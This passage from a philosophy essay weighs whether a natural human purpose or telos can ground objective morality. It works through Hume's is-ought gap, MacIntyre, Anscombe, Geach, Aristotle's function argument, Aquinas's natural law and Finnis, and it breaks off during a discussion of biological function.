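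Carlsmith replies that consent and method both matter. He would welcome attempts to change his mind with thought experiments but not by rewiring his brain. He adds that believers in objective morality need the same distinction, because even a true morality would not entitle them to brainwash everyone into accepting it. These are good reasons to prefer argument, but they concern how people should treat one another. They do not show that a person who changes his ultimate values after an argument has corrected a mistake.

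### Where justification stops

Ben can also apply the critics' demand for justification to their own view. Every chain of reasons ends somewhere. The heir buys claret because he enjoys it, and has no further reason for wanting enjoyment. Anna studies because understanding develops her human capacities, and she thinks she should develop them because that is the human telos. If Ben asks why she should care about her telos, she must either stop there or give another reason, which he can question in the same way. If a value is brute whenever no further reason supports it, then hers is as brute as the heir's.

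The critics answer that some stopping points make more sense than others. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* presents Anscombe as holding that some series of "Why do you want that?" questions must end with an answer that shows the thing to be desirable, after which it is pointless or impossible to go on asking. A man who says he puts mud on his knee because it stops the pain has given such an answer, and there is no point in asking why he wants the pain to stop. If he says that he wants the mud because it is mud, he has explained nothing. So the fact that all reasons run out does not make wanting relief from pain as unintelligible as wanting to turn on radios.

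This answer helps Anna less than she might hope. Enjoyment and relief from pain are among the best places to end a chain of reasons, and we can cite either without mentioning a natural purpose. Suppose a friend asks a father why he gets up at night, and he says that the baby is hungry. The friend will be satisfied and have nothing more to ask. If the father adds that feeding the young belongs to the natural end of human beings, the friend can now ask why he should go along with that end.

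Anna can reply that the father need not think about his telos. She uses the idea to explain why the questions stop at hungry babies and sore knees but not at mud and radios. Food, health, company and knowledge suit the kind of animal humans are. Mud is good for an earthworm, which has a different nature. This is a strong case for part of premise 2, since what is worth having plausibly depends on the sort of creature that has it.

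However, something can depend on a creature's nature without depending on its purpose. Ben can say that humans naturally enjoy company and hate pain, and that this is enough to explain which answers satisfy them. Lewis would say that the basic principles are self-evident. Other philosophers think pain is bad simply because of how it feels. All of them can accept, without appealing to a telos, that some stopping points are better than others.

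Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 2. Many of the critics' opponents can grant that something must make an ultimate end worth having, and materialists already deny that purposes are basic to nature. The critics still have to show that only a natural end could make an ultimate end worth having, which both Humeans and defenders of objective value without a telos deny. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued from history that moral language made sense when people believed humans had a function and stopped making sense when they gave up that belief.

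## Does the gap between "is" and "ought" depend on denying that humans have a function?

MacIntyre's historical argument targets the last paragraph of Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume says there that every moral writer he has read begins with claims about what is the case, such as that God exists or that people behave in certain ways, and then switches without warning from "is" to "ought". Hume thought this change was easy to miss and very important. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

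Anna seems to infer an "ought" from an "is" when she says that human beings have capacities for understanding and friendship and concludes that the heir ought to have used his. Ben can accept the first claim and ask how the second follows from it.

Later philosophers turned Hume's request into a rule that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. They often call it "Hume's Law", although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that they disagree about how to read the passage. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Charles Pigden distinguishes two versions of the rule using the argument "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife". This has the same invalid form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". The conclusion about Fritz follows only because of what "bachelor" means, and the argument becomes formally valid if we add the premise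 that no bachelor has a wife. Pigden calls such a premise an analytic bridge principle, meaning a statement true by definition that links the words of the premises to those of the conclusion. Someone could therefore claim that logic alone never takes us from "is" to "ought" or, more strongly, that logic and definitions together never do.

Pigden has proved a version of the weaker claim, but he thinks it reveals little about ethics, since it is equally impossible to derive a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. The stronger claim is more interesting and more doubtful, and Pigden argues that Hume did not accept it. Shortly before his paragraph on "is" and "ought", Hume wrote that a person who calls an action vicious means only that he feels blame when he contemplates it. If that definition were right, a fact about someone's feelings would entail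 a moral conclusion. Pigden thinks such definitions are false. MacIntyre proposed defining human beings by what they are for instead.

### A moral scheme with a part missing

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that medieval moralists had inherited a three-part scheme from Aristotle: human nature as it is before training, human nature as it could be if it reached its telos, and the rules and virtues that lead from one to the other. Similarly, a piano student starts with clumsy hands, could become a good pianist, and has a book of exercises to get her there. If everyone kept the book but forgot that there was such a thing as playing well, the exercises would look pointless, and studying beginners' hands would not explain why anyone should do them.

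According to MacIntyre, Protestant theologians and the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, taught that the fall of man had destroyed reason's power to discover the human telos. The Jansenist Blaise Pascal thought that reason could establish only facts and mathematical relations. These theologians still believed that humans had a telos and that God had revealed it. Later philosophers gave up both the theology and Aristotle, and so lost the telos altogether. MacIntyre points out that Hume grew up a Calvinist and had read Pascal. If he is right, the view that reason can judge only means comes partly from theology, which counts against critics who blame materialism for it.

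Eighteenth-century philosophers such as Hume and Kant still held that people should keep promises and act justly. They tried to justify these rules from human nature as it is, Hume from the passions and Kant from the structure of reason. MacIntyre thought they were bound to fail, because the rules had been meant to correct human nature as it is. He had sketched the same decline in a 1959 essay, which Mahon quotes in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*. At first moralists told people to do something because it would bring them happiness, then because God commanded it as the way to happiness, and then simply because God commanded it. Finally, they said only "Do this," without giving a reason.

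"Bound to fail" is too strong, because a rule can restrain some of a person's desires by serving other desires. Hume explained promises this way: greedy people find that they do better when everyone keeps them. MacIntyre asks, as Hume also did, why someone should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit them and nothing bad would follow. The heir is in this position, since his brother is too sick to retaliate and the town approves. MacIntyre says that Hume eventually answered by appealing to sympathy for others, which MacIntyre dismisses as "a philosophical fiction". That is unfair to Hume, because most people do feel some sympathy. But the heir feels none, so Hume can't give him a reason to pay, whereas the old rule made no exception for people like him.

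### Watches and sea captains

MacIntyre also argued that Hume's Law is not a timeless truth of logic. Some philosophers had based it on the principle that the conclusion of a valid argument can contain only what is already in the premises. The logician A. N. Prior attacked that principle in *The autonomy of ethics* (1960), and MacIntyre credits him with the counterexample that "He is a sea-captain" entails "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do."

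The inference is valid, but the captain can't learn from it whether he ought to go down with his ship. Pigden's *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989) defends an amended principle that allows for such cases. If a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can replace it with any other word of the same type and the argument will still be valid. We can replace "ought" with "refuses", for example, and it follows equally well that the man refuses to do whatever every sea captain refuses to do. The word "ought" therefore contributes nothing to the inference. MacIntyre conceded that the captain's "ought" has no substantial content and rested his case on a different kind of example.

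If a watch keeps very poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. If a farmer gets better yields than anyone else in the district and his cows win all the prizes, it follows that he is a good farmer. Neither inference seems to need an extra premise about value, because "watch" and "farmer" are functional concepts, which include what the thing is for and so what counts as a good one. MacIntyre claimed that "human being" was once a functional concept too. People who used it that way could infer from facts about the heir that he lived badly, as easily as we infer that a watch is bad because it loses time. On this view, Hume's Law became true of moral arguments only when people stopped thinking of human beings as having a function.

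The British philosopher Peter Geach had already argued, in his 1956 article *Good and Evil*, that "good" works in a way that suits this theory. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. But we couldn't learn that something is a good car by finding out separately that it is good and that it is a car. The meaning of "good" depends on the noun it describes, much as "big" does, since a big flea is still a small animal. This dependence doesn't make "good" a matter of taste. Geach compared it to "the square of". There is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square, but once we know the number, its square is fixed.

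Geach went on to conclude that nothing is simply good or bad. If he was right, "pleasure is good" and "pain is bad", said without any noun in mind, have no clear meaning. Philosophers could then no longer say that pain is bad just because of how it feels, and anyone judging the heir would have to ask Anna's question, whether his life was a good human life. But Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, points out that someone can think a nuclear missile is an excellent missile and still think it is evil. People also understand what "famine is bad" means. Geach seems to be right that "good" usually needs a noun, but wrong that it always does.

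### What follows from a bad watch

Pigden roughly defines a good X, as in "a good watch", as one that is or does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are required to be or do. The requirements can come from people's purposes, convention or morality. For watches, they come from people who want to know the time, so "this is a bad watch" means roughly that the watch does poorly what people want watches to do. That is a fact about the watch and its users, and Hume had no reason to deny that it follows from other facts.

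It doesn't follow from a watch being good or bad that anyone ought to do anything. MacIntyre himself mentions that someone might want a watch to throw at the cat, and that person would make no mistake in picking one that has stopped. We could add the premise that people ought to choose good watches, but then the premises would already contain an "ought". The watch example therefore refutes the claim that facts never entail evaluations of any kind, but it doesn't answer Hume's question about "ought".

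The American philosopher John Searle offers a closer parallel to the heir's case. He argued in 1964 that a man who has promised to pay someone ought to pay, because promising includes taking on an obligation. If Searle is right, Anna doesn't need the oak to show that the heir ought to have paid, since he promised to. Pigden, taking up a criticism by R. M. Hare, replies that the argument establishes only a qualified "ought". According to the rules of chess, a player in check ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. Likewise, according to the rules of promising, the heir ought to pay. But whether he ought to follow those rules at all can't be settled by the meaning of "promise".

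The same difficulty arises for "good human being", as one of Geach's own examples shows. When we call a man a good burglar, we describe him accurately by the standards of burglary without praising him. An officer planning a commando raid might have reason to choose him over a clumsy burglar. But the burglar has no obligation to burgle well, and he could give up burglary.

Geach thought that being human differs from being a burglar because a burglar can retire, but nobody can stop choosing how to act. He concluded that calling something a good or bad human act bears on everyone's choices. But the heir chooses how to act every day, and he chooses whatever he will enjoy most. The fact that he can't avoid choosing doesn't mean he must choose by the standard for human beings rather than his own. As Pigden argues, such judgements reliably guide only people who share the requirements behind them.

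### Is "human being" like "watch"?

Geach admitted that "good human being" is harder to explain than "good knife". Pigden thinks the explanation can't succeed in the way MacIntyre needs. Nobody understands the word "cobbler" without knowing that cobblers are supposed to mend shoes, but a child can know what human beings are without believing that they are supposed to do anything.

That is surely true of modern English, and MacIntyre could say that it is the change he was describing. In the older tradition, he wrote, to be a man was to fill a set of roles, such as member of a family, citizen, soldier, philosopher and servant of God, each with its own purpose. People who thought of one another this way did not have to search for a human function.

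Roles bring back the problem of the burglar, though. Roman law allowed fathers to execute their children or sell them into slavery, and we can ask whether a man who lived up to Roman expectations really was a good father. If that question makes sense, the meaning of "father" does not settle it. Pigden's explanation is that people first form beliefs about what fathers ought to do and then build those beliefs into the role. If so, earlier moralists got from "is" to "ought" easily because their society had already built the "ought" into their concept of a human being.

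Pigden, an atheist, allows that a creator could have given human beings a function that does not depend on what any society expects. If God made them for a purpose, they have a function much as watches do.

### Anscombe's missing lawgiver

God also has a central place in Anscombe's essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), but as a lawgiver rather than a manufacturer. Anscombe saw nothing mysterious in the ordinary "ought", as in saying that a machine ought to have oil because running without it is bad for the machine. Aristotle's ethics often uses "ought" in this way, but she argued that it has nothing like the modern "morally ought", which sounds like a verdict. In her view, "ought" acquired that sense during the centuries when Christians thought of ethics as God's law and of wrongdoing as breaking it. Many people later stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept using "ought" in that sense.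 She compared this to people still calling each other criminals after they had abolished and forgotten criminal law and its courts. She advised dropping the moral "ought" and asking instead whether an action is, for instance, unjust.

Kenneth McIntyre, in *Practical Reason and Teleology*, a critical study of Alasdair MacIntyre, quotes Anscombe's remark that terms like "moral duty" are "survivals" from an earlier conception of ethics. He takes that conception to be belief in a human telos. This fits her view that moral philosophy would need an account of human flourishing, but not her history of the moral "ought". Aristotle believed in a telos but had no moral "ought", so bringing back the first would not bring back the second. On her account, Anna might show that the heir lived badly and was unjust to his brother, but she would need a lawgiver to add that he was morally bound, in the full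 modern sense, to do otherwise.

MacIntyre acknowledged a deep debt to Anscombe's essay but said that his own argument was rather different. In *After Virtue* he held that medieval people used "ought" both to say how to reach their true end, or telos, and to report what God's law required. If so, modern people lost both the telos and the law, and functional concepts could restore only the telos. His own chapter on the Middle Ages suggests that people can believe in a binding law without believing in a telos. He describes the ancient Stoics as having given up the idea of a telos while keeping a law of nature that bound everybody.

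Neither Anscombe's history nor MacIntyre's proves that moral words are empty now. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept using the word after splitting one. Perhaps "ought" has gained a new basis in the same way. The two philosophers can fairly reply that physicists can say what they now mean by "atom".

### MacIntyre changes his mind

MacIntyre spent much of his later career looking for something to fill the gap he had found. In 1981 he thought Aristotle's idea of a human telos depended on a "metaphysical biology" that we must reject. He was also dissatisfied with a general appeal to human flourishing, because Aristotle, Nietzsche, Hume and the New Testament give incompatible accounts of it.

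MacIntyre turned to social life instead. He defined a practice as a cooperative activity, such as chess or farming, with its own standards of excellence and with goods that people can get only by taking part. A chess player could earn money in other ways, but she can get the satisfaction of a fine endgame only by playing chess. Practices also require virtues. In Kenneth McIntyre's example, a student of Latin needs the honesty to admit what he doesn't know and the justice to accept correction from someone who does. MacIntyre then described a whole life as a quest for the good, undertaken within a tradition.

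Burglary is also a problem for this account. A gang of burglars can cooperate, train apprentices and admire skilled work, and some of its members will need courage, so the explanation of why burglary is a bad way to spend a life has to come from outside burglary.

MacIntyre himself decided that the social account of the human good needed a metaphysical basis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* dates his move to Aristotle, his return to Christianity and his turn to Aquinas to the years between 1977 and 1984. In a prologue to the third edition of *After Virtue* (2007), he wrote that a purely social account "was bound to be inadequate" without such a basis. He now believed that practices and traditions can work as they do only because human beings have an end by nature.

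He added a biological basis in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), though "not an especially Aristotelian one". There he stressed how much humans have in common with other intelligent animals, such as dolphins, and described the virtues people need because they depend on one another. This gives Anna a better way to talk about the heir's brother than the oak did. Everyone begins life helpless and most people are sick at some point, so humans need others who will go on caring for them when they can offer nothing in return.

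But these changes also committed MacIntyre to a claim he had first tried to do without, that human beings have a purpose that doesn't depend on what their society expects of them. A history of moral language couldn't establish that. When *After Virtue* first came out, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked how any argument could show that human beings have a telos. By 2007 MacIntyre had conceded that Aristotelians can't defeat Kantians or utilitarians by standards they all accept. He claimed only that Aristotelians can explain why their rivals' disputes never end, and that the rivals can't. If true, this would be some evidence for his view, but Kenneth McIntyre doubts that modern moral disagreement is unusual enough to need such an explanation.

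Kenneth McIntyre's main objection is that MacIntyre never says what the single human telos is. In *After Virtue*, the good life is one spent looking for the good life, and two people could look equally hard and find different things. The later books are more specific, but the needs they list, such as food, shelter, friendship and intellectual stimulation, are compatible with many ways of living. Even a watch has more than one purpose. It has to be portable as well as keep time, so a grandfather clock that keeps excellent time would still make a terrible watch.

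The objection is fair, but it weakens Anna's position less than MacIntyre's. If understanding and friendship are two of several natural ends, she can still say that the heir's life fell short. She could not tell Clara and Daniel whether to choose fame or friendship, because a list of ends does not rank them. She would also still have to show that human beings have these ends by nature, and that they are not just things most people happen to want. Aristotle meant his function argument to show this.

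## How is a natural purpose supposed to make morality objective?

Anna needs a human telos that shows what a good life contains, regardless of what the heir wants. Aristotle's function argument is the best-known attempt to supply one.

### From carpenters to reason

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts with ends that people already recognise. Medicine aims at health, strategy at victory and architecture at a house. People want wealth only for what it brings. They want honour and pleasure for their own sake, but also because they expect these to make them happy. Nobody wants happiness for the sake of anything else, so Aristotle calls it the highest good. His word, *eudaimonia*, means living well over a complete life rather than feeling pleased, so the heir could enjoy every evening and still lack it.

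Many readers have accused Aristotle of a simple fallacy, that of arguing that because every chain of choices ends somewhere, all chains must end in the same place. The legal philosopher John Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, replies that Aristotle says only what follows if there is a single end. Happiness then fits the description because the word just means a fully satisfactory life. This rescues the argument but leaves "happiness" almost empty, and Aristotle admits that calling it the chief good sounds like a platitude. To say more, he asks what human beings do:

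1. If something has a function, as a flute-player or a sculptor does, its good lies in performing that function well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. It can't be growing, which plants also do, or perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That leaves activity that involves reason.
4. A good member of a kind does well what every member does. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good one plays it well.
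5. People do something well when they do it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
6. So the human good is rational activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Rational activity includes more than thinking. Aristotle distinguishes a part of the soul that reasons from a part that can obey reason, so a man who masters his temper exercises his function as much as a geometer does.

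Aristotle supports step 2 mainly with rhetorical questions. He asks whether a human being could lack a function when carpenters and tanners have them, and when the eye, the hand and the foot each have one. This doesn't prove step 2, because a whole can lack an aim that its parts have. Each player at the heir's card table is trying to win, but the group as a whole has no such aim. The best reply is that we can't say what an eye or a foot is for without some idea of what the animal does with it, so the functions of the parts depend on a characteristic activity of the whole. *Ergon* (Greek for "function") may mean little more than this. *Notes on Nicomachean Ethics I.7*, a set of university course notes, explains it as a human being's specific activities and capacities. This reading makes step 2 easy to accept but step 1 harder, because a characteristic activity isn't always worth doing well.

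Step 3 seems to assume that whatever is distinctive of humans is good for them. But playing cards for money and forging wills are distinctive of humans too. And if dolphins turned out to reason, reasoning would no longer be distinctive of humans, but it would hardly matter less in a human life. Aristotle's defenders can answer that reason matters because it shapes the rest of life. Humans eat, as horses do, but they also plan harvests, cook and invite friends to dinner. This explains why reason would still matter if dolphins had it, but it doesn't rule out forgery, since a forger may plan flawlessly. Aristotle has to say that the forger lacks one of the appropriate excellences, and the function argument doesn't show that honesty is one of them. He calls the argument an outline to be filled in later, so his descriptions of the virtues have to supply much of its moral content.

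Another objection is that being a good human may not be good for that person. A fine lyre-player may ruin his wrists by practising, and a brave soldier may die at twenty. Aristotle's defenders reply, much as Geach did about the burglar, that nobody can give up being human and do well as something else. For a plant, being in good condition and doing well are plainly the same thing. The soldier's case is harder, because Aristotle must hold that the soldier kept something worth more than the years he lost.

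Ben will say that the heir's life was good for him because he got what he wanted. But Shea and Kintz point out in *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism* that it isn't clear how a desire theorist could informatively explain why getting what we want is good for us. So neither Ben nor Anna has an advantage on this point.

Some philosophers think that ethics needs more than the idea of a good member of a kind. Baker (2017) argues in *The Metaphysics of Goodness in the Ethics of Aristotle* that Aristotle also believed in absolute goodness, and that he thought a best thing makes all other things good by being their end. According to Lee (2023), being good as a human can't by itself explain moral duties. He thinks Aquinas explained them better by holding that a virtuous person is also good "simply speaking".

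### From inclinations to precepts

Aquinas built Aristotle's account of the good into a theory of natural law, the moral law that human reason can know without scripture. In *The Natural Law*, question 94 in one part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether this law contains one precept or many.

He begins by comparing two kinds of reasoning. When people reason about what is the case, they rely on the principle that one must not affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. They can't deduce the facts from this principle, but they need it to reason at all. Reasoning about what to do also has a first principle. Everyone who acts has an end, which they treat as good. The first precept is therefore to do and pursue good and to avoid evil.

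So far this rules out very little. Aquinas adds that reason naturally grasps as good whatever human beings are naturally inclined towards, and he arranges these inclinations in three levels:

| Humans share the inclination with | They are inclined to | Natural law therefore includes |
|---|---|---|
| All substances | Keep existing | Preserving human life |
| Other animals | Mate and raise young | The union of male and female and the education of children |
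| No other animal | Know the truth about God and live in society | Avoiding ignorance and not offending the people one lives with |

By this standard, the heir did well enough at the first level but failed at the third, because he learned little and cheated his brother.

But people also feel inclined towards revenge, idleness and other people's property. Aquinas considers a similar objection, that some people incline by nature to pleasure and others to honours. He replies that an inclination belongs to natural law only to the extent that reason regulates it, so a craving for revenge is not one of its precepts.

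This leaves open how reason regulates our inclinations. We might start from knowledge of what human beings are and approve the inclinations that fulfil human nature. Or we might see directly that knowledge is worth having and revenge isn't. Aquinas's modern followers disagree about which he meant.

### Goodness as the fulfilment of a nature

The contemporary philosophers David Oderberg and Edward Feser start from human nature and defend the metaphysics this requires. In *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, Oderberg (2010) holds that everything has a real essence, which people can at least partly know. For example, gold is the metal with atomic number 79, a fish is a water-dwelling vertebrate with gills, and a human being is a rational animal.

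A thing's essence gives it certain tendencies. Salt tends to dissolve in water, and a plant tends to take water up. Oderberg (2014), in *Being and goodness*, calls these tendencies "appetites", though they need not involve awareness. In his basic, non-moral sense, goodness is the fulfilment of an appetite. Dissolving is good in this sense but isn't good for the salt, because only living things can flourish or come to harm. When a plant gets water or a person gains knowledge, the fulfilment is also good for the plant or the person.

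Critics suspect that Oderberg has slipped a value into a plain fact about salt. He replies with an example adapted from Feser. A parent and child walking in a forest notice a triangle etched by chance in a tree's bark, and the parent remarks that it is a good one. It is good because it closely fits the criteria for being a triangle, whether or not anybody has a use for it. If the parent later uses it to teach the child about triangles, it will be useful because it is a good triangle. The example shows that a thing can meet a standard without serving anyone's purpose. But it doesn't show that meeting a standard is worth anything, since a doctor may call a rash a good example of measles without implying that the rash is worth having.

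Oderberg's answer to Hume is more ambitious. He denies that a value-free description of living things could be accurate, so he doesn't try to derive values from value-free facts. In his view, a description of an oak leaves out something real if it doesn't mention that the roots are for drawing up water and that rotten roots are defective. In the same way, the statement that humans by nature seek knowledge already describes a human good. If he is right, Anna doesn't have to derive an "ought" from a value-free "is", but his answer depends on whether natures and their ends are real.

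Unlike oaks, humans can refuse to follow their nature. Oderberg quotes the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who compared natural law to the equation that determines a curve, except that a human being must conform to it freely. Why the heir should conform is a separate question.

The theory also needs a way to tell which tendencies count. Human beings tend to age, develop tumours and lose their tempers, but fulfilling these tendencies doesn't seem to fulfil human nature. Oderberg can't pick out the right tendencies by asking which are good, since he uses them to explain what goodness is. The problem seems manageable for organs, because a tumour interferes with most of what the rest of the body does, but it is harder for character, because rivalry is about as widespread among human beings as friendship.

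Two other worries are less serious for Anna. One is that a purpose implies a designer. Oderberg argues that the order in nature requires a lawgiver, but he thinks people can recognise a thing's function without considering where it came from. The other is that the theory finds purposes everywhere. *Aristotle Versus the Aristotelians*, a review in Law & Liberty, criticises Feser for giving final causes even to phosphorus and ice, whereas Aristotle gave them to living things and artefacts. Oderberg includes lifeless things because he thinks it would be an "intolerable mystery" if goodness first appeared with life. But digestion also first appeared with life, and people don't find that intolerable, so Anna can leave lifeless things such as salt out of her argument.

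### What is wrong with lying?

The argument against lying shows how a purpose is supposed to produce a moral rule. Feser (2010), in *Is it wrong to lie to HAL?*, defends Aquinas's view that lying is always wrong. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The natural end of our capacity to communicate is to convey what is really in our minds.
2. The natural ends of our capacities help determine what is good for us.
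3. It is therefore wrong to use a capacity while deliberately frustrating its natural end.
4. Liars use their capacity to communicate while deliberately frustrating its end.
5. So lying is always wrong.

The rule is less strict than it sounds. It allows people to keep silent, change the subject, tell jokes, act in plays and use polite formulas such as "He's not in", which callers know may not be literally true. Feser thinks many lies are only mildly wrong. He also holds that nobody can lie to a dog or to HAL, the computer in the film *2010*, because communication takes place between persons and he thinks a machine can't be a person.

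The way people learn language gives some support to step 1. MacIntyre (1994) describes truth-telling as a rule that everyone learns to follow by learning to speak, before any parent explains it. But Catholic moralists have disagreed about the purpose of speech. Feser (2012) quotes a 1958 handbook which reports that some theologians thought speech exists to express what the speaker believes, while others thought it exists to promote human welfare through the exchange of ideas. If a woman hiding refugees tells a murderer at her door that no one is inside, she frustrates the first purpose but perhaps not the second.

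Critics mainly reject step 3, which turns a fact about a capacity into a prohibition. A wine taster who spits out the wine uses his mouth while keeping the wine from nourishing him, and nobody calls him immoral. Feser could reply that the taster is using his mouth for something else, which the rule allows. The woman at the door might say the same about her speech, since she is using it to protect people. Feser would answer that she is still making an assertion, and therefore using speech to communicate.

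The critics can then ask why frustrating a capacity should be immoral rather than just unusual. Feser (2017) tentatively compares it to contradicting oneself. But a liar's aims may be consistent, since she wants the murderer to believe her and chooses her words accordingly. *Futzing Around with Final Causes* (Patheos, 2012) raises a different problem in reply to Feser's claim that glasses restore the natural function of the eyes and bicycles extend that of the legs. It argues that seeing and walking serve wider goals, such as perceiving and getting about, which people can sometimes reach by other means. If speech also serves wider goals, such as living safely together, then frustrating it for their sake isn't obviously a misuse.

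Feser (2015), in *In Defense of the Perverted Faculty Argument*, points out that Catholic textbooks used to contain many such "perverted faculty" arguments. Some of the strongest critics of these arguments have been Catholics. The American moral theologian Germain Grisez denied that the end of a biological process can produce a moral rule on its own. According to Casanova (2020), Henry Davis, an earlier defender of the arguments, seems to have recognised that they have force only when connected with important human goods.

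Trust is the obvious good at stake in lying. First Things' *The Case Against False Assertions* takes up the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia's suggestion that asserting something invites the listener's trust, so a liar breaks faith with someone she has asked to trust her. This better explains why lying to a friend is wrong, but it makes an exceptionless rule harder to defend, because it is not clear that the woman owes the murderer any such faith. In *Can it be Morally Permissible to Assert a Falsehood*, Kaczor (2012) examined several arguments for the exceptionless rule and concluded that none proves it, though it might be true for other reasons.

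### Answers to nihilism, relativism and subjectivism

If human beings do have a telos, Anna can tell the nihilist that moral claims are about whether people fulfil or damage their nature. On her view, the heir's neglect of his sick brother, whose care he stopped paying for, is a defect in him just as rotten roots are a defect in an oak, and it is no more mysterious. A nihilist who accepts that living things have natural ends will find this argument hard to resist, but most nihilists don't.

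Anna can say to the relativist that the heir and his neighbours have the same nature as people in stricter towns, so their code may be mistaken about what that nature requires. Aquinas thought the ancient Germans were mistaken in this way when, according to Julius Caesar, they saw nothing wrong with banditry.

Anna thinks the subjectivist gets the relation between desire and goodness backwards. The Josias' *The Good, the Highest Good, and the Common Good* gives the example of thirst, following the lecturer Duane Berquist. Animals get thirsty because water is good for them, not the other way round, and an animal that had lost its thirst would still need to drink. The heir may likewise need friendship and justice without wanting either. Ben can agree that water keeps animals alive whether they want it or not. But he will doubt that staying alive is good for a creature that doesn't care about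 it at all, and doubt even more that justice is a need like water.

The theory doesn't require everyone to live the same way. Aquinas held that the most general principles, such as acting in accord with reason, are the same for everyone and known to everyone. More specific rules hold only in most cases. For example, people should usually return what others have left with them for safekeeping, but not to someone who wants it to attack their country. The more details a rule includes, the more often it fails. Aquinas also thought that an act could be virtuous for one person and vicious for another because their circumstances differ. So the theory can allow Clara to choose fame and Daniel to choose friendship, as long as neither does anything unjust to get it.

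Aquinas explains other disagreements as mistakes. He thought passion, bad habits or a poor natural condition could corrupt people's reason, and that this had happened to the Germans. He may be right, but the Germans could have said the same about him. His explanation is convincing only if we can identify corrupted reasoning without relying on its conclusions. A settled account of human nature might let us do that, but Connell's theologians disagreed even about the purpose of speech.

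### Does natural law need a theory of human nature?

Grisez and Finnis think that natural law doesn't need to start from such an account. *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (Grisez 1965) criticizes a common picture of Aquinas's method, in which people find in their conscience a command to do good. In this picture, they then compare an action such as stealing with human nature, see that it doesn't fit, and deduce that they must not steal.

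Grisez argues that Aquinas believed in many basic precepts, all of them self-evident. He means that nothing more basic supports them and that people who understand them well enough can see that they are true, not that they are true by definition, as "stealing is wrong" is if "stealing" means taking things unjustly. Inclinations provide the material for these precepts. A curious child grasps that knowledge is worth pursuing once she starts to think about what to do, without first having to learn that human beings are by nature knowers. Even the precept to pursue good isn't yet a moral command, because wrongdoers such as thieves also act for the sake of something they see as good.

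In *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, Paterson shows how Finnis uses Hume's point about "is" and "ought" against the traditional method. From "My essence tells me to pursue X" it doesn't follow that I ought to pursue X, unless we add that I ought to pursue whatever my essence tells me to. Finnis therefore starts with goods that practical reason grasps directly, such as life, knowledge and friendship. Morality enters when people choose among these goods. Reasonable choices stay open to all the basic goods, and bad ones unduly restrict them. On this view, the heir's mistake was to arrange his life as if friendship and knowledge hardly counted.

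Finnis accepts that human nature matters, but he argues, following Aquinas, that we know a thing's nature through its capacities, its capacities through its acts, and its acts through their objects. For human beings, those objects are mostly the basic goods, so we learn what human nature is partly by already knowing that friendship and knowledge are good. His ally Robert George adds that these goods fulfil us because of our nature, even though we don't discover them by studying it. Similarly, people knew that water quenches thirst before chemists could explain why.

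Oderberg thinks this abandons the foundation. He agrees that people learn about the good through their inclinations, but he argues that they also need some knowledge of human nature to tell sound inclinations from unsound ones, and that they can't learn what is good for others just by attending to their own desires. He gives the example of patients who will never regain consciousness. Some people argue that these patients' lives have lost their value because life is good only as long as it allows the pursuit of other goods. Oderberg replies that the other goods are worth pursuing only if life itself is good, and he thinks no amount of reflection on our inclinations could settle which side is right. Finnis can reply that seeing the point of friendship isn't the same as noticing an urge for it, and that someone who sees the point can also see why friendship would be good for others. But if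 a thoughtful person says he doesn't see the point, Finnis has no deeper premise to offer.

Paterson thinks the traditionalists are right about Aquinas, who regarded practical and theoretical reason as two uses of one intellect and based moral truths on facts about human nature. But he thinks Finnis is right about ethics, and that Finnis's theory should stand on its own merits, without Aquinas's authority.

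The dispute matters because the Aristotelian critics argued that only a natural end could make an ultimate value worth having. If Finnis is right, natural law ethics may not need premises about final causes in nature. The basic precepts in Grisez's account depend on the ends that people can see reason to pursue, and a materialist can agree that people act for ends. Anna could then tell the heir that knowledge and friendship are worth having for their own sake, without deciding whether nature has any purposes. She would still have to explain to Ben how reason can recognise such goods, and why her confidence in them is more than a strong and widely shared desire.

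## Can biology supply a human purpose without final causes?

Biologists gave up Aristotle's final causes long ago, but they still say that the heart is for pumping blood. They don't say that it is for making a thumping noise, although every beating heart makes one. Doctors call a leaking heart valve defective, and they don't just mean that it is unusual. If a materialist can make sense of such claims, Anna may be able to take her standard for human lives from biology. She would then not need Aristotle's metaphysics or Finnis's view that people can grasp directly which goods are worth pursuing.

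### Why hearts are for pumping

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, the offspring inherited similar hearts, and the noise made no difference. Philosophers call this the selected-effect account because on this view a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it.

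Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, gave a more exact definition, which *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (Millum, 2006) illustrates with sparrows. A sparrow inherits mottled brown feathers from its ancestors, and it has them partly because predators overlooked mottled birds, so the feathers are for camouflage. A nest isn't copied from an earlier nest in this way, but the behaviour that produces nests persisted because nests protected chicks, so the nest is for protecting chicks.

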